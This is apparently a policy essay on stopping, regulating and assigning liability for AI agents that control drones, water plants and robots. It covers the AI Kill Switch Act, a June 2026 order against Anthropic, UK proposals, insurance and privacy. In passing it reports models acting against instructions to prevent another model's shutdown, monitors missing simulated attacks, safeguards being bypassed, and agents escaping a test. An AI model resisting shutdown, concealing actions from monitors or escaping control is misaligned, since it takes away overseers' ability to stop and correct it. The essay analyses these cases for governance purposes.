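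Even a finished code would not replace an external stop, because training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models, given a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, acted against their instructions to protect it. Even a perfectly obedient model cannot prevent harm if the order to stop never reaches it, or if the fault is in the autopilot or a stuck valve. The brake, the recall credential and the switch for the chlorine pump must therefore work without the model's cooperation, and the operator should test them while the agent is still running and sending commands.

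## Who may order an agent stopped

A stop switch is useful only if someone has the authority to use it and enough information to know when. If the delivery firm's dispatcher starts sending drones into danger, at least six parties could claim the right to stop it. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Who | What they can see | How fast they can act | How they might misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
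| Operator | Instructions, commands and telemetry | Seconds to minutes | Puts off a stop that would cost it money |
| Developer | Text going in and out of the model, across many customers | Minutes to hours | Keeps a profitable model running, or cuts off a rival |
| Infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company | Accounts, computing use and network traffic | Minutes, once it decides | Puts pressure on a customer that is also a competitor |
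| Regulator | Reports from companies and other agencies | Hours to weeks | Punishes companies that the government dislikes |
| Police | What is happening at the scene | Minutes, if trained officers are nearby | Bring down lawful drones, such as one filming a protest |
| Court | Evidence from both sides | Hours for an emergency order, months for a full case | A rival could seek an order just to disrupt a business |

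The operator has the best view of the machines and can stop one drone without stopping the rest. But a company that runs agents on another company's model can shut down only its own integration, as Goryachev points out in a blog post. If the same fault affects a thousand customers, only the model's developer can stop it for all of them at once.

Developers can miss many attacks, however. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half the attacks were never detected and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

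Cloud companies control the computers, but a large AI system runs on many of them and can't be shut off at a single point. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Whoever issues the licences could then stop a system even if its developer refused, but doing so would also stop harmless work on the same chips.

A regulator can compel a company to act if it refuses. Goryachev notes that since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures as strong as withdrawing a general-purpose model from the market. That power is better suited to dealing with a lasting defect in a model than to stopping a drone already in the air.

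### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

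The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export rules that treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Under those rules, officials can send one company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time they had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

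He finds the legal framework plausible but doubts that it covers everything the order did. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software this way, so the House passed a bill in January to extend them.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models also had.

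American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a security researcher who read the findings and thought the testers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The order was still unpublished when ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* appeared, and its author thought it almost impossible for outsiders to know who was right.

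Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the letter for applying no stated standard. The letter rested on disputed technical facts and came while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. He argues that Congress must set standards and a process before the government switches models on and off.

Any operator whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that Friday evening, regardless of what the operator's machines were doing. The order also raised concern abroad. Four days later, the British MP Chi Onwurah cited it as a reason to worry about public services that depend on American suppliers, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of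 a "kill switch" in American technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers large AI suppliers, not customers such as the delivery firm.

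The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require these suppliers to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

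- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or by getting access to its own parameters without permission.

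Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm. A model that hid one trivial action from its monitor would therefore meet the definition, while a drone agent that killed nine people through a simple navigation error might not.

Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to act. The Secretary works through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the incident and can range from suspending one account to shutting down the model.

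The company must then preserve the model's parameters and telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Homeland Security would check this through an audit, an inspection or similar means and send Congress a report on the incident.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or switching operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The backup matters most to anyone running machinery, but the bill doesn't make the Secretary require one.

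A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer by then, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days after it is issued. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

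At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

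The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the test used a model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the bill covers any action an agent takes outside its test environment.

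### A proposed last-resort power in Britain

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let the government shut down the building where an AI model runs, as well as the model. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the new clause with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent. Computer Weekly reports that Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed it.

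The clause would allow regulations that empower a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

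Unlike the American death threshold, this allows action before anyone has died. It also covers deliberate misuse of an AI system by people, since the compromise need not result from the system acting on its own.

The clause is stronger than the American bill on preparation and review. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving orders and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed a site or turned off its systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, which the American bill doesn't provide for. However, a data centre may run hospital records and water-plant software as well as the dangerous agent, so closing the centre could create a second emergency.

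The Commons debated the clause with many others on 16 June. It rejected several additions to the bill at this stage, including a register of hostile foreign powers, which lost by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By August, the bill was in the House of Lords, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) listed further proposals.

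### What police may do to a drone

American law on stopping drones is much narrower than either proposal. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and jamming its radio link is generally illegal too. For years only a few federal departments had exemptions, so a police officer who found drone 117 hovering over the school could look for its operator but could not lawfully force it down.

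The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended counter-drone authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. An interim rule followed in 2026. Officers need federal training and certification, and they may use only equipment on a federally approved list. They may act only when there is a credible threat to people or to a protected place, such as a large public event, a power station or a prison. They can then track the drone, warn its operator, take over or disrupt its controls, seize it or, if necessary, destroy it. School caretakers and delivery firms, for example, do not have this authority.

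These conditions specify in advance who may act, with what equipment and against which threats. A mistake usually means losing one drone, although a falling drone can hurt somebody. The AI Kill Switch Act names the decision-maker just as clearly, but one mistaken order under it could affect every customer of a model.

The narrow power has two weaknesses when a software agent flies the drones. Bringing down drone 117 doesn't stop the dispatcher from sending drone 118 to the same place, so police also need a quick way to reach the operator. And if the nearest certified team is half an hour away, most of the flights recorded in the A50 research would have ended before the team arrived.

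### Should the authority exist before the emergency?

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". He considers the June order proof, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that let them choose only between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He compares his bill to the powers agencies already have to recall contaminated food and defective cars. The comparison is imperfect because a model can disappear from thousands of businesses in one evening, while a recalled car usually stays with its owner until a garage repairs it.

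The June case also supports his bill less than he suggests. The government complained that a tester had got past the model's safeguards. According to public accounts, no model had resisted shutdown, pursued its own goal or killed anyone, so there was probably no covered incident to trigger the emergency power. The bill also leaves the export rules in place, so officials could send the same letter again on the same evidence.

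Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies who decides. It only partly settles what can be shut off, because it lists the possible measures but leaves their order and limits to later rules. It is weakest on evidence, because the Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the text doesn't state how certain the Secretary must be or require an independent expert to check the finding.

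CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory off switch for AI would give attackers a target at a time when power grids and water systems are coming to depend on AI agents. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it.

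This overstates how much the bill would change. A developer that hosts its own model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill doesn't require a separate switch controlled by the government. But an attacker who could forge an order, or break into the system that carries it out, might stop machines across the country. The British clause's secure channels and regular exercises would reduce that risk.

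Foreign operators also have to worry about genuine stop orders, which can harm them too. During the Commons debate, an MP said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A British water plant that runs on an American model is in a similar position, even if its operators trust the United States more than China, so it needs a fallback that works without the foreign supplier.

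### A false alarm and a late order

The evidence needed for a stop should depend on what the stop costs. If the only concern is money, a stop is worthwhile when

*chance that the alarm is real × harm the stop would prevent > cost of the stop*

Suppose a hijacked dispatcher could cause $10 million in damage, and suspending the delivery firm's account for a day would cost $20,000. The suspension makes sense if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the alarm is real. Shutting down the model for all 10,000 of its business customers, at the same cost each, would cost $200 million a day, which is 20 times the damage even if the alarm were certainly real. A full shutdown makes sense only if the danger extends well beyond one customer or if narrower measures have failed.

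A false alarm would be expensive under the House bill because an appeal doesn't pause the order. If the company appealed at once and the Secretary took the full five days to admit the mistake, the customers in this example would lose $1 billion. Requiring a court's approval first would avoid that loss, but the delay could be fatal in a real emergency. A better compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately and expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The government would then have to show a judge its evidence while the events were still recent.

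In another hypothetical case, a model update causes the agents at 40 water plants to lower the chlorine dose. The operators at each plant see only their own readings and may blame a sensor. The developer sees the agents' commands but doesn't measure the water. A regulator that received reports from several plants could notice the pattern first, which is the best argument for giving a government some power to act.

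The House bill would give Homeland Security little help here, because the incident reports it requires come from developers. If a developer took the full 15 days to report, the towns would drink under-treated water for more than two weeks unless a plant or a local health department noticed sooner. Plants should therefore also have to report unexplained agent behaviour within hours. An early report should let the regulator order a small step, such as returning to the previous version of the model, before it has enough evidence for a shutdown.

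No official can act within seconds, so the operator needs authority to ground its fleet without asking anyone. Government orders are for dangers that last hours or days and affect several operators, or for an operator that refuses to stop.

Even a justified order can cause an accident if it takes effect without warning. The House bill requires the company to notify operators only after the order is issued, and it sets no minimum notice period. For models that control machinery, the order could first block new tasks, including launches, then give operators time to bring their machines to a safe state, and finally stop the model. If the model itself were steering drones into people, the operator would have to cut it off at once.

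## Holding operators responsible after harm

Even a prompt stop may not prevent the drone from hitting someone. Who has to compensate that person depends largely on the monitoring records.

### From the accident to a defendant

The operator first has to keep its own systems from destroying the evidence. Many programs overwrite old logs automatically, and repairs can destroy evidence too. If the developer corrects a fault without keeping a copy of the faulty version, nobody can test that version later. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system involved in a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect findings about the cause. A firm with a grounded fleet can't wait weeks for a repair, so it should copy everything before fixing the fault.

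Investigators next reconstruct the event from the commands, telemetry and alarms. The hardest question is usually whether the accident would have happened without the fault. Kolt notes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they couldn't run on human ones. One rerun proves little, since the model's answers vary, but many reruns allow an estimate. If the agent takes the harmful action with probability *p₁* when the fault is present and *p₀* when it is absent, the chance that the fault caused the action is roughly

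*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

Suppose engineers restore the dispatcher and run it 100 times with a faulty wind reading and 100 times with the correct one. If it launches the drone 97 times with the faulty reading and twice with the correct one, the probability that the fault caused the launch is about 98%. That would meet the standard civil courts generally apply, which is that a cause must be more likely than not. If the dispatcher had launched 30 times with the fault and 20 times without it, the probability would be only 33%. The method requires the original model, which the AI company may have retired, so the purchase contract should require the company to keep old versions available for investigations.

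The investigators then have to work out who could have prevented the accident. When several parties could have, each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a shopping assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to delegate shopping to an unreliable system. Even the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking.

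Shavit and colleagues want the industry to agree on best practices for each party, so that investigators can identify who departed from them. They also say that at least one human entity, which can be a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic AI system causes. This would prevent everyone from shifting the blame and leaving the victim with nothing, but the paper makes no strong recommendation on who should pay. Arbel and colleagues demand less, since they accept that the law may hold no human liable for some of the harm that agents do.

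### What the injured person has to prove

Under negligence, a person or company must pay for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. An operator makes much the same comparison when it decides whether to stop an agent. A court makes it afterwards, so it needs to know what the operator knew at the time.

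Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was careful. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however much care people take. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the EU, the injured person has to prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. American law is similar for manufacturing defects, but for design defects, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

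| Rule | What the injured person must prove | What monitoring data can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused the injury | Which alarms went off, who saw them and what they did |
| Strict liability | That the defendant's activity caused the injury | Whose agent sent the machine |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | Which version was running and how it departed from its specification |

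Kolt also looks to agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, for guidance, without arguing that it applies directly to software. A principal's liability depends partly on how much it controls its agent, so if the law were applied mechanically, an operator could reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. A more useful part of agency law makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or keeping an agent. Under a comparable rule, the delivery firm could be liable for choosing a dispatcher that nobody had tested in high wind, or for keeping it after a month of near misses, even if no one made a mistake on the day of the accident.

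Agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts whether the limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Blycha and colleagues think existing law is adequate, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable rather than whether anyone foresaw the exact sequence of events. Anyone can foresee that a drone in high wind might hurt a person below, even if nobody expected the dispatcher to misread a forecast. They apply the same reasoning to agents that staff install without permission. Directors have to keep themselves informed, so they ought to know about such agents even if they don't.

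### Should the operator or the developer pay?

One position is that the operator should pay because it chose the deployment. A drone delivery firm, for example, decides to fly parcels over a town, earns money from the flights, and can ground the fleet. A victim can also identify the firm through the drone's registration. Judges have not let operators blame their software. In 2024, as Blycha and colleagues recount, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the delivery firm can't inspect or retrain the model, so making it pay for a hidden flaw won't get the flaw fixed unless the firm can pass the cost on to the model's developer.

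The opposing position is that the developer should pay, because only it can change the model, one correction protects every customer, and it usually has more money. But a developer that sells the same model for managing calendars and operating cranes doesn't know how dangerous each use is. It would have to charge calendar users for crane accidents or ban the model's use in cranes. If the model were open-weight, the developer also couldn't deliver the correction to everyone who had downloaded a copy.

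Kolt also notes that agency law expects more care from specialists, which suggests a higher standard for an AI agent built for one field than for a general-purpose agent working in that field. The risk is that large developers might respond by not building specialised agents, leaving them to companies with less money and weaker safety work.

A lawsuit may soon clarify developers' legal duties to the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. OpenAI was running the agents itself in the Hugging Face attack, so a ruling might not settle a developer's duties when a customer runs the agents.

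The third position divides liability by control. Kolt would consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm depends on what the party knew, such as the results of safety tests, and on whether it could change the agent's design or operation. The shares would vary with the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility, whereas the company that made a consumer diagnosis app might bear more for its product.

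Dividing liability by control is the fairest of the three approaches, but the victim shouldn't have to wait while companies argue over their shares. For physical harm, the operator should pay the victim in full and then recover the developer's share. The operator would need the developer's records to recover that money. Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents widen the existing gaps in what model companies, system providers and deployers know, so the operator should secure access to those records in its contract. This arrangement fails if the operator can't pay.

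### Insurance without a loss history

Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, and operators of some machines already need it. The EU requires commercial drone operators to hold liability cover of roughly $1 million or more. California has required driverless-car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Unlike a bond, insurance pools risk across many operators, which makes a large payout affordable for a small firm. An insurer can also offer a lower premium to a firm that keeps tamper-evident logs, or refuse cover to one that can't stop its agent.

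The usual objection is that insurers can't set a price without a record of losses, and AI agents that run machinery don't have one yet. Suppose the delivery firm's 200 drones each fly four hours a day and injure nobody in the first year, a total of 292,000 flight hours. After *n* hours without an injury, the true rate could be as high as about *3/n* per hour, at 95% confidence. For this fleet, that means up to about three injuries a year. At $300,000 each, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $900,000. Ten years without an injury would lower the upper limit to $90,000, but the dispatch software will have changed by then.

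Shared models add a second difficulty. If one faulty update affects every firm that uses the model, the claims all arrive together. Car insurers rely on accidents being mostly unrelated, so that the premiums of drivers who make no claims cover the claims of the rest.

Neither problem makes insurance impossible. When the US Congress required nuclear plants to carry insurance in 1957, the industry had almost no accident record. Private insurers covered the first $60 million per accident, and the government promised up to $500 million more. A similar scheme for AI agents could cap each insurer's losses from a single fault. Records of near misses would also help insurers estimate risk, because a fleet has far more near misses than injuries.

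Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open question, and warn that it would impede the use of agents unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the exposure. That is a good reason to introduce strict liability and insurance together, starting with machines such as drones, for which some cover already exists.

### European law: logs, oversight and incidents

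*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow those instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

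These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. It also moved machinery into a separate regime, so the duties won't cover every dangerous machine. The running examples would probably fall under the following rules.

| System | Source of the duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Water-plant agent that sets chemical doses | The AI Act itself, if the agent is a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
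| Warehouse robot | Machinery rules that the Commission must amend | 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery drones | Aviation rules, whose authors must take the Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

The second row leaves a gap in operators' duties. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the Act's design requirements and four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Those four articles place duties on the provider. Article 26 isn't on the list, so under these rules neither the warehouse that runs the robot nor the delivery firm would have to keep logs for six months or appoint a competent overseer. However, European drone rules include some record-keeping duties.

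The water plant's position depends on the new definition of a safety component. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system that only optimises performance won't automatically count if its failure creates no such danger. An agent that sets chlorine doses would therefore probably count, even if its seller describes it as a way to save chemicals.

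If a provider put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, that unit and later ones are also exempt from the duties until the design changes significantly. This could give a vendor a reason to release an agent in November 2027. Providers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that would cover a publicly run water plant.

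Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the operator, becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the gravest cases, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to act. An operator must immediately report an incident to the provider first and then to the authorities, and it takes over the provider's reporting duty if it can't reach the provider. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty covers almost no systems before then.

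### European law: compensation

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for injured people, but they can seek it under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing a defect must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is on the market.

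The directive makes logs more valuable to both sides. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption, and good logs would be the best way to do so.

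The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and sellers, so it would not normally cover the delivery firm unless the firm had substantially modified the product. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, including claims against operators, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against operators therefore depend on national law. In Germany, for example, whoever keeps an aircraft, including a drone, is strictly liable for injuries it causes on the ground.

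### American law and the AI Incident Reporting Act

In the United States, state law mostly governs liability for accidents. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. Utah has a narrower rule that stops businesses in consumer protection cases from escaping liability by showing that generative AI made the offending statement.

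A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as risky to report certain events within seven days, or sooner if serious harm was imminent or under way. Penalties could reach $2 million for each day of a violation. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the bill, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

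The bill's list of events includes attempts to evade human oversight, theft of a model's parameters, and abilities that could help someone attack infrastructure or build a weapon of mass destruction. It also includes near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented harm, which most incident rules leave out. Ordinary accidents aren't on the list. If a delivery drone injured a pedestrian because its dispatcher misread a forecast, nobody would have to report it unless the Secretary added such accidents by regulation. The bill also requires only developers to report, so the delivery firm would never have to report anything.

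### A bystander under drone 117

Suppose the software house sends out an update at 02:00 that makes the dispatcher read wind speeds in metres per second as kilometres per hour, so a wind of 14 metres per second looks like one of about 4. The drones' limit is 10 metres per second. At 14:06, the dispatcher launches drone 117. At 14:15, a gust throws the drone onto a pavement, where it breaks a woman's shoulder. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $300,000.

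In the first version, no alarm went off before the accident and the logs are complete. They contain the correct forecast, the dispatcher's misreading and the version number, and the telemetry rules out a fault in the motors. The woman has a strong product liability claim against the software house. Her negligence claim against the firm is weaker, because the firm ran the agreed tests on the update and grounded the fleet two minutes after the crash. She could still argue that a cheap wind sensor at the depot would have prevented the launch. Under strict liability, the firm would pay her the $300,000 and use its logs to recover the money from the software house.

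In the second version, the firm deletes its logs after 30 days and the woman's lawyer writes after three months. A public weather station recorded the wind, so she can prove that the drone flew in wind above its limit. Many courts would let a jury infer carelessness from that, since drones don't normally fall on people when the firm flying them is careful. Without the logs, the firm can't show that the update was at fault, so it may have to bear a loss that it could have passed on. If the firm deleted the logs after it should have expected a claim, a US federal court can order measures to make up for the missing evidence. The court can tell the jury to assume that the logs were unfavourable only if the firm meant to deprive her of them.

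Even the AI Act's six-month retention period would be too short in such a case, because the revised directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The firm should therefore set aside every record of an accident on the day it happens, regardless of when it normally deletes records.

In the third version, the logs are complete and contain an alarm. At 13:40, a monitor reported that three other drones were drifting off their routes. A supervisor dismissed the alarm, the 61st of the shift, after four seconds. Pausing launches for ten minutes to investigate would have cost the firm $400. If ignoring such an alarm leads to a $300,000 injury once in 500 times, the expected loss is $600, so by Hand's test the firm was negligent even though the alarm was probably harmless. The supervisor's workload doesn't excuse the firm, because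 the firm chose the monitor and the number of staff.

A court might then assign 60% of the fault to the firm and 40% to the software house, making their shares $180,000 and $120,000. If the software house is bankrupt, some states let the woman collect the full $300,000 from the firm, while others limit her to $180,000. She might also receive punitive damages if the firm knowingly disregarded a serious danger.

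### Do monitoring duties discourage operators from looking?

The best evidence against the firm was the alarm it ignored, and that evidence existed only because the firm had a monitor. A lawyer might therefore advise other firms not to install monitors, so that they don't create similar evidence against themselves.

Suppose a firm's drones would injure three people in ten years without a monitor, and each victim would have a 40% chance of proving negligence. With a monitor, the drones would injure only one person, but the logs would raise that person's chance to 90%. At $300,000 per injury, the firm would expect to pay $360,000 over the ten years without the monitor and $270,000 with it. The monitor would save the firm only $9,000 a year, although it would prevent $60,000 a year of harm. If the monitor costs $20,000 a year, the firm would be financially better off without it.

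Strict liability removes this incentive, because the firm would pay for every injury anyway and the monitor would save it the full $60,000 a year. Negligence can have nearly the same effect if courts treat the lack of a monitor as careless in itself. If that raised the unmonitored victims' chance of winning to 90% as well, the monitor would save the firm $54,000 a year. Blycha and colleagues' view that companies answer for what they ought to know is consistent with this approach. The approach would work best with a clear minimum standard for monitoring, so that a firm couldn't argue afterwards that nobody expected it to have a monitor.

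Lawmakers can also protect people who report problems. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in court, and governments couldn't base an enforcement action on the report, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Europe offers weaker protection for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

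Aviation has a longer record with this approach. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A scheme for AI agents could likewise waive penalties for reported near misses but not for injuries.

The protection should cover the report but not the underlying log. The American bill protects only material that a developer creates solely for reporting, and the developer remains liable for anything that others can prove independently. If the protection also covered the log, the delivery firm could keep the 13:40 alarm out of court by mentioning it in a report.

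## Privacy and the power of those who watch

A log detailed enough to settle a lawsuit also records a lot about people who did nothing wrong. The delivery firm's records show who ordered what, when each clerk was working and who was in the garden when a parcel came down. Anyone who can read these records gains some power over those people.

### Whose privacy is at stake

A drone's Remote ID message reveals the position of its control station, which for a hobbyist is usually where they are standing. A company has less to fear from this, but tracking its drones may expose its customers. Wing argues in *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* that a drone's complete flight path and history can be more sensitive than its identity. Wing delivers by drone and wanted a different rule, but the point is sound. A neighbour who saw drones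 from a pharmacy land in the same garden every Monday could guess that someone there was ill. Thieves could use the data too. Aissaoui, Deneuville and colleagues (2022) note in *UAV Traffic Management* that someone who can anticipate a drone's path can intercept it.

Monitoring an agent exposes more than the location of the people who instruct it. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of a person's business, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. This information may also be easier to collect, because everything passes through the company that runs the agent.

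Workers have little choice about being recorded. The warehouse robot's laser scanner has to detect anyone who steps into the robot's path, and a month of its records would also show how fast each worker walks and how often they take a break. If managers use those records for discipline, workers have a reason to stay out of the scanner's view or cover it. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system, but the warehouse robot falls under the separate machinery rules, which don't include that duty.

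Bystanders usually don't know that a machine has filmed them or whom to ask about it. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police had used search warrants to get video from Waymo's cars. Operators can blur faces before storing the video, but then investigators can't use the video to find a witness.

### What location records give away

Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that a phone's location history can reveal where its owner lives, works and worships, which medical offices they visit and which friends travel with them. This doesn't require much data. In the case that led to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's records, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. They picked out some of the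 phones, got two hours of movements for those, and then asked for three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

Removing names from location records protects people only weakly. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of them, even though the records gave the time only to the hour and the place only to the nearest antenna.

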